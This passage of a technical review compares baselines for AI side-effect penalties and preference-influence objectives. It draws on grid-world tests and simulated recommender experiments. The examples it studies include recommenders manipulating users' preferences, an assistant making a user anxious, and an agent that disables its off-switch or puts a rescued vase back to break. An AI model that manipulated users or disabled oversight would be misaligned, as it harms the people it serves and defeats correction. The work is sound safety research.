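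| Unambiguous desirability | Follows a policy with $EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$ for every reachable $\theta$ |

In the last row, $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ grades every step.

The initial reward uses a fixed-state baseline, because it judges every step by the person's starting standard. This works for Bob if he starts with his original views. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers by chance, it exposes him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They also illustrate it with a version of the cooking game *Overcooked* in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. A player who cares only about delivering plates is about to put an onion in a pot, which would raise the score. The robot blocks her, because if she came to enjoy that task, she would deliver fewer plates.

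The natural-shifts reward evaluates each step using the $\theta$ the person would have had at that step under inaction. Suppose a listener's taste would drift from pop to jazz over a year without any recommender. At the end of the year, the recommender would earn reward for recommending jazz under the natural-shifts reward, but still for pop under the initial reward.

Real-time reward uses the person's actual $\theta$ at each step, which is why Bob's conversion increased the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a result for deterministic problems in which $\theta$ has two possible values and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the best available without it, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. The constrained objective is meant to prevent this by ruling out every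 policy that alters the course of $\theta$.

Unambiguous desirability allows influence as long as the policy scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among the policies that meet this condition, the agent picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other policy among them is better under some reward function and at least as good under all the rest.

### Leaving the natural course while grading by it

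Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike being one. If the assistant does nothing, he keeps both his ambition and his present life.

The natural-shifts reward for every step is therefore based on the ambitious Derek's standard. Suppose he gives 10 to each step he spends as a poet and 0 to each step of his present life. If the assistant encourages him from the first of ten steps, he is a poet for the other nine, and the assistant's return is 90, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Derek himself rates each of those nine steps at −10, the figure in the paper, for a total of −90.

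The life that scores best by the standard of Derek's natural course happens to change him, so the best policy takes him off that course. The objective uses the course only to judge outcomes, which doesn't give the assistant a reason to keep him on it.

In another of their examples, the agent changes $\theta$ as a means to an end. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He aims for two units a day, drinks one, and rates his day at −1. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. The calm Charlie, who aims for two, would rate this day at 0, but the anxious Charlie rates it at −5 because he misses his new target and worries about it. The natural-shifts reward favors making him anxious.

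The incentive survives because the natural-shifts reward replaces $\theta$ only in the grading, while the actual $\theta$ still affects what happens next. Carroll and colleagues list Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective as similar, but it also replaces the fragile variable in the rules for how $s$ changes. If the designers computed Charlie's drinking as though he still aimed for two units, the assistant would gain nothing by making him anxious. This replacement would not help Derek, however, because his dislike of poetry is a by-product of becoming a poet and contributes nothing to the score. The assistant would still encourage him.

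### Checking the optimal policies

The paper includes a table of optimal policies for five examples. Besides Bob, Derek and Charlie, there is a recommender that can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but makes her lose trust in the recommendations. There is also an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has more energy she does. For the starting points in these stories, the policies are:

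| Objective | Bob | Derek | News or clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Inaction | Encourage | Clickbait | Inaction | Make anxious |
| Natural-shifts reward | Inaction | Encourage | Clickbait | Inaction | Make anxious |
| Constrained real-time reward | Inaction | Inaction | News | Inaction | Inaction |
| Unambiguous desirability | Inaction | Inaction | News | Inaction | Make anxious |

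The top two rows are identical because nobody in these examples changes under inaction. Bob keeps his views, Derek his ambition and Diana her tiredness, so the natural-shifts reward equals the initial reward. The examples prove that the natural-shifts reward can fail, but they don't test it in the situation it was meant for, such as the listener who moves from pop to jazz.

For Derek, Charlie and the clickbait recommender, the paper adds that the initial-reward entry holds for any initial $\theta$. This can't be right, because if Derek started out as an unhappy poet, every step would be evaluated with a reward function that reflects his dislike of poetry, and another row of the same table lists inaction as the best policy under that function. The mistake doesn't affect the results for the starting points used in the stories.

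### Why so often only inaction is left

In the clickbait example, showing news counts as doing nothing, so the constrained objective leads to inaction in all five cases. This is partly because the agents in such small examples can do hardly anything except change $\theta$. A real recommender could also make videos load faster, and the constraint would allow this if it had no effect on what users wanted.

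Few useful actions are like that, though. Carroll and colleagues note that any choice of content on social media will influence the user. The constraint also requires two whole distributions to be equal, so a feed violates it whether it gives one reader in a thousand a new hobby or radicalizes everybody. Designers could permit a small difference, as Kanwal and Tran do, but they would then have to decide how much influence is acceptable.

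Unambiguous desirability is also strict because it rules out any policy that does worse than inaction under even one reachable $\theta$. Suppose the system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories in $k$ of ten steps. By his original standard, the ten steps are worth $10(10-k)-100k=100-110k$, compared with 100 for inaction, so even one exposure rules the policy out. That seems right for Bob. But a policy can also be ruled out by a $\theta$ that only manipulation could produce, and more values of $\theta$ are reachable when a system has more ways of changing people. A more capable system could therefore have fewer acceptable policies.

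Charlie is the only one of the five for whom the rule allows more than inaction, and the result is worrying. Whether he aims for two, three or four units, he would rather drink two than one, so making him anxious passes the test. Yet his rating of his days falls from −1 to −5. None of his reward functions penalizes the change to a more anxious $\theta$, because each one scores the water he drinks by a fixed standard. Carroll and colleagues mark this policy as hard to assess. They acknowledge that people in their model can't directly express preferences about how they themselves change, and they suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes.

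These results depend on what counts as doing nothing. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues chose showing news, because they expect a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, to show news by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. On a platform that shows clickbait by default, the user would lose her trust under inaction. The constrained objective would then require the recommender to start with clickbait, so that she lost her trust when she would have under inaction.

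They defend assuming a do-nothing policy as useful for theoretical analysis. That is a good defense when the aim is to prove that an objective can fail, but it is weaker for an objective that designers intend to train on, because an arbitrary choice of default then determines what the agent learns to do. The motivation for unambiguous desirability is to improve on a world where the system doesn't exist, but its formula is slightly different because it compares the policy with a system that exists and does nothing.

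### Side effects without an incentive

Derek's case is an example of the wider problem of side effects that remain without a control incentive. Farquhar and colleagues relate this problem to a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, *Counterfactual control incentives*. The post concerns variables that have *mutual information* with the agent's score, meaning that knowing one gives you information about the other. An agent may push such a variable in a consistent direction even if the variable doesn't affect the score.

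Suppose the designers score a recommender by the clicks a user would have made with her January tastes. With those tastes, she would click on 40% of angry articles and 30% of calm ones. Each angry article also makes her slightly angrier. The recommender shows her an angry article every time, and it would do the same if the articles had no effect on her. It has no control incentive over her anger, but she may be much angrier after a hundred articles.

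If the articles she liked best were as likely to calm her as to anger her, the side effects would tend to cancel out. The causal graph is the same either way, so the designers can't use it to tell which case they are in. Better training also makes the systematic effect stronger. A recommender that picks at random from a pool in which half the articles are angry shows her an angry one half the time, while one that has learned her January tastes perfectly shows her only angry ones.

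Carroll and colleagues deliberately include such cases in their definition. Their example is an agent rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible. If random behavior happens to shift people's preferences, their definition counts this as an incentive for influence, whereas under Everitt and colleagues' definition the agent has no control incentive. The narrower definition helps determine whether an agent has a reason to plan around a variable, and the broader one helps determine whether the variable will change.

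Removing the control incentive is therefore enough only if the variable is stable. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the device that computes a reward. They point out that a manipulable variable is, by definition, unstable under at least some behavior, so any claim of stability depends on what the agent is likely to do. Their case for the stability of political beliefs seems weaker for a personalized feed, because a voter whose views withstand competing influence from several parties may still be swayed by a feed that always pushes in the same direction.

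### Is the baseline a good standard?

Inaction may itself leave a person on a bad course. Diana's example has the same numbers as Bob's, with 10 and −100 while she is tired and −100 and 100 once she has energy. The rules that protect Bob from conspiracy theories therefore also leave Diana on the couch. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the right answers differ in the two stories, no general objective can get both right from the mathematical structure alone. One could deny that they differ, since a tired person may have good reasons to want to be left alone, but that is a judgment about Diana's life that can't be assessed from the numbers.

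They also object that, under the natural-shifts and constrained objectives, a system would not help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway. For an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot, such influence can be the main reason to build the system.

One reply is that a baseline can be a cautious point of reference without being an ideal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses it in this way. Its *baseline value* is the return people can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and this value marks the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. An agent may exceed it by any amount. To measure how bad a shortfall is, the paper adds an *orthogonal value*, which is the expected return of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. With $V^\varnothing$ for the baseline value and $V^\perp$ for the orthogonal value, performance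 $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V\le\eta V^\perp+(1-\eta)V^\varnothing$$

Here $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. In a grid world from the paper, $V^\varnothing$ is about 7.8 and $V^\perp$ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less has undone at least half of the difference between them. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state that people have already brought about, and the other 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. The baseline therefore includes the results of people's efforts to get what they want, which is some reason to respect it.

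The paper acknowledges that the baseline value can fall below the orthogonal value, for example if human activity makes things worse, but calls such examples contrived. That may be true for a whole society, but it is less convincing for one person's state of mind, since people become addicted or isolated even when no AI system is involved.

Using the baseline as a threshold also requires a ranking of outcomes, which designers often lack for a fragile variable. A deviation penalty needs only a distance, so it penalizes improvement as much as damage. Unambiguous desirability uses the rankings of the person's own possible selves, but in four of the five examples there is no option that those selves all rank above inaction.

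### Defaults in theories of harm

Formal theories of harm also need a default. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, measure harm by how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead compare the person's actual utility with a default utility and consider whether the agent's action caused the loss. Suppose a doctor leaves a treatable patient untreated. The doctor has caused no harm if the default action is to do nothing, but may well have caused harm if the default utility is that of a patient who receives ordinary care. To set a default utility, someone has to decide how well off the patient should be, but they don't have to forecast what inaction would lead to.

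A third approach is to rank the actions in advance. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest ordering them by severity or cost, and count a person as harmed if a higher-ranked action leaves her worse off than a lower-ranked one would have. Their formal definition is slightly different, since it requires the higher-ranked action to perform better on average. The agent's utility for an action $a$ is then

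$$R_t(a)=Y_t(a)-\beta\cdot\mathrm{HR}(X_t;a,a')$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome, $a'$ is the reference action, $\mathrm{HR}$ is the probability of harm for people in state $X_t$, and $\beta$ is a weight. In their example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two steps. Operating on everyone at both steps gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is the worse choice in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the rate of harm.

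Unlike a deviation penalty, this utility doesn't penalize an agent for leaving people better off than the default would. But it compares only the immediate outcomes of two actions from the patient's present state, so it can miss delayed harm, as stepwise inaction can. Li and colleagues also let a reference policy supply $a'$, but they still compare one step at a time.

Like many path-specific effects, the probability of harm depends on facts about individuals that no experiment can reveal. Li and colleagues therefore assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's two possible outcomes. Suppose each treatment's outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and surgery is better by 1 on average. With the same data, their formula gives a harm rate of about 24% if $\rho=0$ and about 1% if $\rho=0.9$. They recommend trying a range of values for $\rho$.

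They did so with synthetic records of 8,916 HIV patients. With $\rho=0$ and $\beta=3$, their method reduced the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.122, while the average outcome fell from 6.06 to 5.32. The results for $\rho=0.5$ and $\rho=1$ were similar. But the harm rate for the policy that ignores harm is 0.268 at every value of $\rho$, although by their formula it should vary with $\rho$. The comparison therefore doesn't show how sensitive the estimates are to this assumption.

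## Grid-world experiments on baselines

Carroll and colleagues calculated what a perfect optimizer would do. Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers tested which baselines cause bad behavior in practice by training agents in *grid worlds*, small simulations where an agent moves from square to square. The fragile variable in these worlds is usually the state of one object, such as a vase or a dish of sushi. The penalties mostly measure changes in what the agent could still do, including changes to the object.

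### Sushi and a vase on a conveyor belt

In a 2019 revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe two worlds with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In the sushi world, the belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. Getting there takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent pushes the dish off the belt on the way. In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off.

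Their main penalty, *relative reachability*, averages the agent's loss of access to every possible state $x$, compared with the access it would have from the baseline state $s'_t$:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;x)-R(s_t;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $R(s;x)=\gamma_r^{N}$, where $N$ is the number of steps the agent needs to get from $s$ to $x$. If it can never get there, $R$ is 0. Krakovna and colleagues kept this penalty fixed and changed the baseline. They scored the desired behavior as 1 and the bad behavior as 0, and averaged over 20 training runs. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, the results were:

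| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 (takes the dish off the belt) | Good |
| Inaction from the start | Near 1 | 0 (rescues the vase, then puts it back) |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Near 1 | Good |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the object off the belt in both worlds because this keeps each world closer to how it started. This is right for the vase but wrong for the sushi.

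The agent without a penalty does well in both worlds, so these worlds test for harm that a penalty *introduces*. A good score doesn't show that a baseline prevents harm the agent would otherwise have done.

Whether the agent puts the vase back also depends on the reachability discount $\gamma_r$. If $\gamma_r=1$, only states that the agent can never reach again count as losses. An agent that has rescued the vase can still break it, so it has no penalty to remove by putting the vase back. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, a broken-vase state that is three steps further away than under inaction has a reachability of about 0.97 instead of 1. The resulting penalty is small, but the agent incurs it at every step and gains nothing by leaving the vase safe, so it has an incentive to put the vase back.

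Krakovna and colleagues also tried absolute versions of the penalty, which count new abilities as well as lost ones. With the start-anchored inaction baseline, every absolute version led the agent to put the vase back. This result is more relevant to a deviation penalty on $z$, which also counts changes in both directions.

One penalty did not lead the agent to interfere with the sushi, but only because it had no effect on the agent's choices. It measured only how hard it was to return to the starting state, which is impossible once the belt has moved, so the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

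### The same comparison with another penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran a similar comparison with attainable-utility penalties in *Conservative Agency* (2019), the paper with the off-switch example. They gave the agent 30 random auxiliary reward functions and penalized it for changing how much reward it could earn from them. The agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Each level had one possible side effect, and causing it took 2 points off a score the agent could not see.

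| Baseline | Crate stuck in a corner | Collision with a person | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet kept from a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction from the start | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

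In the first three columns, a penalty with any of the three baselines stopped the agent from wedging the crate or hitting the person, a benefit that the belt worlds could not show. In the last two columns, the agent was already safe without a penalty, and a badly chosen baseline made its behavior worse.

A version of stepwise inaction without rollouts failed only the off-switch level, for the reason given earlier. It learned by trial and error instead of planning with a model, so the lack of rollouts was not its only difference.

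Stepwise inaction with rollouts passes all five levels, but this is weaker evidence for the baseline than it seems. Turner and colleagues designed it to avoid offsetting, and one of the levels tests for offsetting. None of the levels resembles the case of the open front door, where stepwise inaction fails.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for being able to carry out other tasks later, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state. Without a baseline, an agent that could reach that state in $n$ steps gets a bonus proportional to $\gamma^n$. The agent loses the bonus for every task that requires the vase if it breaks the vase, but it also has a reason to take the customer's sushi, because some later tasks involve sushi.

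To remove that incentive, they imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start. If it would need $n'$ steps for the same task, the bonus in a deterministic world becomes proportional to

$$\min\left(\gamma^{n},\gamma^{n'}\right)$$

If the customer has eaten the sushi in the reference world, the reference agent can never complete a task that requires the sushi. The second term is then zero, so saving the sushi earns no bonus. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, no policy earns a larger total bonus than the baseline policy.

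The experimental results match the proof. An agent with exact values took the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. An agent that estimated the values with a neural network took it an average of 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. In four other worlds, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the baseline made no difference. The neural-network agent broke a vase in its path 0.12 times per episode with or without it, compared with once per episode for an agent without any bonus.

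These experiments compare a start-anchored baseline with no baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also recommend start-anchored over stepwise inaction, but they argue for this with the door example and did not train agents to compare the two. They also did not run the vase-on-a-belt test, where a start-anchored baseline is weakest. They show that their bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic worlds, so the 2019 results suggest that, with discounting, the agent would rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt. They accept this in their appendix and rely on a better task reward to prevent it.

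According to the appendix, the proof doesn't carry over to worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10% of runs. The agent should leave the person alone in those runs and keep the vase intact in the other 90%, so the baseline has to reflect whether the person was going to come in during that particular run. In a simulator, the designers can reuse the random seed, which gives the shared randomness described earlier. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

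### SafeLife and a world that keeps changing

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. SafeLife adds *spawners*, which produce new living cells at random, and an agent that can create and destroy cells. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. The reward does not depend on green patterns, which are fragile, or on yellow ones, which spawners keep regenerating.

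Even a brief visit by the agent can change the later course of a chaotic pattern, so comparing the board with a single inaction state would count almost everything as damage. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore compare two distributions:

1. Let the agent play until some time $t$, then let the board run without it and record the next 1,000 states.
2. Run a copy of the starting board without the agent until $t$, and record its next 1,000 states too.
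3. For each type of cell, calculate how often it occupies each square in each set of states.
4. Measure the least costly way to turn one map of frequencies into the other.

The penalty for moving a cell by $k$ squares is $\tanh(k/5)$, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.96 for ten. The penalty for adding or removing a cell is 1.

The method needs the distribution of boards that could have existed at time $t$, but each set of 1,000 states comes from a single run. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore assume that the undisturbed board is approximately *ergodic*, meaning that each kind of state appears about as often over one long run as it does across many separate runs at a given moment. They think this is reasonable for SafeLife because patterns soon settle, repeat or regrow, and the small board limits the rare structures that could behave otherwise.

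This assumption hides outcomes that depend on an early accident. Suppose an undisturbed pattern settles permanently on the left or the right of the board with equal chance. A single run shows only one of these outcomes, however long it lasts. If the pattern settles on the other side in the run with the agent, a harmless agent will appear to have moved it.

Averaging over time also hides temporary effects. In the astronomy example, the user's interest at step 5 was 46 with the film and 40 without it. If it kept fading by 2 points a step to zero in both cases, her average interest over the next 1,000 steps would differ by only about 0.13. The method is designed to ignore short disturbances to a yellow pattern that grows back, but a bad month may matter to a person even if she recovers.

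The measure isn't exact for random patterns either. With 1,000 samples, an untouched yellow pattern still shows a deviation of about 0.1 on the normalized scale. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it would take 4,000 samples.

### Training agents in SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley used this comparison only to score agents. In training, they penalized every cell, except the agent and its goals, that differed from its starting value, because this didn't require simulating the board without the agent. On static boards, the penalty helped somewhat. At a weight of 1, damage to green patterns in the building task fell from 0.35 to 0.21, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

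In a removal task with spawners, a starting-state penalty caused far more damage than it prevented. A weight of 0.5 reduced green damage from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised yellow damage from 0.09, about the level of sampling error, to 0.91. The agent had learned to destroy newly generated patterns to keep the board close to its starting state. The sushi experiment showed the same kind of interference on a smaller scale. In the building task with spawners, the same weight left yellow damage at 0.09, so a starting-state penalty doesn't always lead to interference.

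*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a stepwise penalty in SafeLife. At each step, the penalty depended on how much the agent's action, compared with doing nothing, changed its estimated ability to earn one auxiliary reward. That reward came from a network that summarized the board as a single number. In the building task with spawners, this agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. An agent with a starting-state penalty wandered and usually earned nothing.

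On static boards, the starting-state penalty often protected green patterns better than the stepwise penalty did, though it reduced reward more. In a static removal task, the stepwise penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. The starting state is a sensible baseline on these boards because nothing changes by itself, so the agent causes every difference from it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, since one penalty counted changed cells and the other measured changes in ability. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the training boards. *Conservative Agency* is better evidence about the baseline, although it covers far smaller worlds.

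Another successor, *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), kept SafeLife's average over later states as its test. It used the information about side effects to train a separate safety agent meant to work across tasks, instead of adding the penalty to the main agent's reward.

### Stepwise inaction since 2025

More recent work has kept the stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its grid world on a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash vats, some of which have a person trapped inside.

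Tong and colleagues reject the starting state because it penalizes changes the agent didn't cause, and start-anchored inaction because it can penalize a single action many times. Stepwise inaction counts each action once and never penalizes doing nothing. They use it both in a penalty for side effects and in a bonus for helping others:

$$R_{\text{nse}}=\frac1N\sum_i\left|\min\big(0,\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\right|,\qquad R_{\text{emp}}=\frac1N\sum_i\big(Q_i(s^{\text{others}},a)-Q_i(s^{\text{others}},\varnothing)\big)$$

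Each $Q_i$ estimates how much of a random reward the agent could earn after an action, and $N$ is the number of random rewards. To calculate the bonus, the agent applies its own estimates to the other person's position.

In the simplest level, a vat with nobody inside blocks the shortest path. Without the penalty, 4% of vats survived, compared with over 99% with it. In a similar level with a person in the vat, an agent trained only to reach the goal rescued the person 98.7% of the time because the vat was in the way. Adding only the penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%, and adding the bonus as well raised it to 99.8%. Under stepwise inaction, leaving somebody in a vat is the default and incurs no penalty, so the agent needs a separate incentive to rescue them.

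The results were less clear-cut in an empty-vat level with a more complicated layout. On average, a third of the vats still broke under the full reward, although Tong and colleagues describe the agent as going around them.

They didn't vary the baseline, and their grid world couldn't have tested their objection to using the starting state as one. Neither the vats nor the trapped people move by themselves, so doing nothing from the start leaves the world in its starting state, and the starting-state and start-anchored inaction baselines are the same. The experiment supports combining a penalty with a bonus for helping, but their case for stepwise inaction rests on the earlier work.

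*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also describes attainable utility preservation as comparing each action with a baseline action from the same state. In its definition, the designer chooses the baseline action, which does not have to be inaction.

### Do-nothing actions, exact copies and visible damage

In most of these worlds, the agent can safely do nothing, but Krakovna and colleagues (2018) describe an agent that is driving on a winding road and would crash if it did nothing. A stepwise penalty won't count coffee the agent spills in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

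The experimenters could also copy the world and run it without the agent. The 2018 study used a perfect model for this, and SafeLife's scoring starts from an exact copy of the board. In the 2020 future-tasks experiments, the agent instead learned from its own experience what happens when it does nothing, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried this. This worked about as well as a perfect model, but the worlds were small and the agent could try doing nothing thousands of times, which a recommender can't do with a user.

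The experimenters could also measure the damage. In the 2018 study, they tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a measure that included the damage. Designers have no such measure for a fragile variable. The 2020 study used a more practical rule for its exact agents, choosing the largest weight that still let the agent earn the full reward for its task. That rule works when the task is to collect three coins, but not for a recommender that earns a little for every click, because it has no full reward to check against.

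## Experiments with simulated recommender users

A simulated user's tastes are numbers in a program, so researchers can read them directly and give the same user a different feed. They can't do either with a real person. But researchers also have to write the rules for how the tastes change, and those rules largely determine the results. The main experiments on baselines date from 2020 to 2022 and use small neural networks.

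### Users who come to like what they see

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each article type $y$, which determines what they click. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts an article of type $\hat y$ at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The site then updates two numbers:

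$$g_x\leftarrow g_x+0.03\,W_{x,\hat y},\qquad W_{x,\hat y}\leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003$$

Finally, it rescales the user's interests so that their squares add up to 1. Seeing an article therefore always makes a user more interested in its subject and slightly less interested in everything else.

Suppose there are only two subjects, and a user's interests are 0.80 in politics and 0.60 in cooking. After 100 political articles, her interests are about 0.88 and 0.47. After 100 articles that alternate between the subjects, they are about 0.78 and 0.62. If she sees no articles, they don't change.

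The recommender is a network trained to predict clicks. It learns from each click separately, so its training doesn't account for how today's article makes tomorrow's click easier to predict. The network could become more accurate by changing the users, but it doesn't learn to do so. Krueger and colleagues call this kind of incentive *hidden*.

Population-based training can reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 networks, each with its own copy of the site. After every ten steps, they replaced the least accurate fifth of the networks with copies of the most accurate fifth, so a network that had made its users more predictable was more likely to be copied. Over 20 trials, networks trained this way became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate networks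 changed users' interests less with population-based training than without it.

The researchers can't have run exactly the published equations. With ten interests whose squares add up to 1, the stated click rule gives no article more than about a 24% chance of a click, so no network could reach 60% accuracy. The finding that selection speeds up the change may well still hold, but the equations are little help in estimating how large the speedup is.

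### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is *context swapping*, which moves every network to a different copy of the site after each step. If a network makes one copy's users more predictable, the network that replaces it there gets the benefit. Selection compares the networks with one another, so helping another network gives the first one no advantage.

Context swapping worked in a much simpler test, in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to care only about the present step, so none should have cooperated, but many did when population-based training used a large population, even if selection took place after every step. One explanation is that an agent that is cooperating now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it tends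 to be collecting the reward when selection takes place. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten agents.

Context swapping failed on the news site. Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by treating context swapping as a restricted form of default-policy baseline. When a network moves to a new copy, the other networks have already shaped the tastes of the users there, so those networks act as the default policy. Context swapping differs from a proper baseline in two ways.

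With 20 copies of the site, a network returns to its starting copy after 20 steps and can benefit from what it did there. Selection happens every ten steps, so this can't help the network within a single round, but it can in a later one. A duplicate may benefit sooner if selection places it just behind the original in the rotation, because it then reaches each copy of the site one step after the original has left.

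The copies also drift apart. They all start with the same users, but after several hundred steps a certain type of user might love football in copy A and cooking in copy B. To judge one recommendation in copy A, the designers need to know what A's users would have liked next if they had seen something else, and that would still be football. Context swapping instead tests the network on B's cooking fans, whose tastes differ because of hundreds of earlier recommendations. In the cooperation test, an agent leaves behind only its last choice, so the copies don't build up different histories.

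Restarting the baseline from the actual users at each decision would avoid this second problem. Krueger and colleagues thought context swapping unsuitable for the news site, because the best recommendations may differ between copies of the site once their users differ. They tested it anyway and found that it slowed learning without population-based training. When they used that training, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the change in users' tastes.

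Farquhar and colleagues got a somewhat different result in their version of the site. Users' tastes changed less at first, because the networks learned more slowly, but changed more in the end. Training on many different groups of users had made the networks more accurate, and a more accurate network shows people the same subject more often.

### Three baselines on the same site

Farquhar and colleagues used the site to test their path-specific objective, treating users' interests as the fragile variable and their loyalty as part of the robust state. They ran 20 networks for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. They changed the setup to make ten recommendations per step instead of one, and to define a user's interest in an article as the probability that she would click on it.

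The baseline affected only the score used to decide which networks to copy. Farquhar and colleagues calculated that score as though users' interests had followed a fixed-state, natural-evolution or default-policy baseline. The default policy chose articles at random.

All three baselines slowed the change in users' interests by similar amounts, with the default policy doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before, which is what Farquhar and colleagues wanted. None added more than 15% to the training time.

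The simulated site could hardly have distinguished the three baselines, because a user's initial favorite subject usually remains her favorite under each of them. The fixed state keeps it, the natural-evolution rule strengthens it, and a random feed raises every interest equally on average, without changing their order. A network therefore gets the best score by recommending the original favorite, whichever baseline the designers choose. The designers would need users whose favorites change under the default, like the listener who drifts from pop to jazz, to tell the baselines apart.

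The default policy's small lead is also hard to interpret, because Farquhar and colleagues measured success by how far interests had moved from their starting values, which again uses the fixed-state baseline. If a random feed is the right standard, they should measure the distance from the interests that a random feed would have produced. The default policy may lead because a random feed makes interests more equal, so a network gains less by repeatedly showing the user's favorite.

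Only the selection score used the baseline, while each network kept learning from its actual users' clicks. A network whose users had become interested in new subjects would learn to recommend those subjects and then score badly on the baseline tastes. Selection may therefore have favored networks whose users had changed least. In the formal definition of the objective, the agent's later actions also respond to the imputed tastes, so this incentive to keep users' tastes unchanged doesn't arise.

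Which baseline looks right also depends on how the simulated users behave when nobody recommends anything. On this site their tastes don't change, so the fixed-state and inaction baselines are identical. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead assumes that each user has an innate opinion. In one of its simulations, a platform keeps recommending content at 1 to a user whose innate opinion is −1. Her opinion drifts as far as the model allows if she keeps consuming the content at the same rate, but returns to −1 if she consumes less and less. For such a user, the starting value is a good forecast of where her opinion would end up without the platform, even if it has already drifted far from that value.

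### A random feed as the default policy

Farquhar and colleagues' random recommender, which never learned anything, also changed users' interests. It has no incentive, so its effect is a direct test of whether the fragile variable is stable. On this site the variable is not stable, though this follows from the rule that users like whatever they see.

The direction of the change matters too. In the example with two subjects, the mixed feed brought the user's interests closer together, while the political feed moved them further apart. A designer might consider the first change harmless. Tastes would then count as stable under a random feed but not under an accurate one. Even without a control incentive, an accurate recommender keeps showing each user what she likes, so tastes kept changing under all three baselines.

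A random feed can influence real people too. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite earlier research in which users closely followed even random recommendations.

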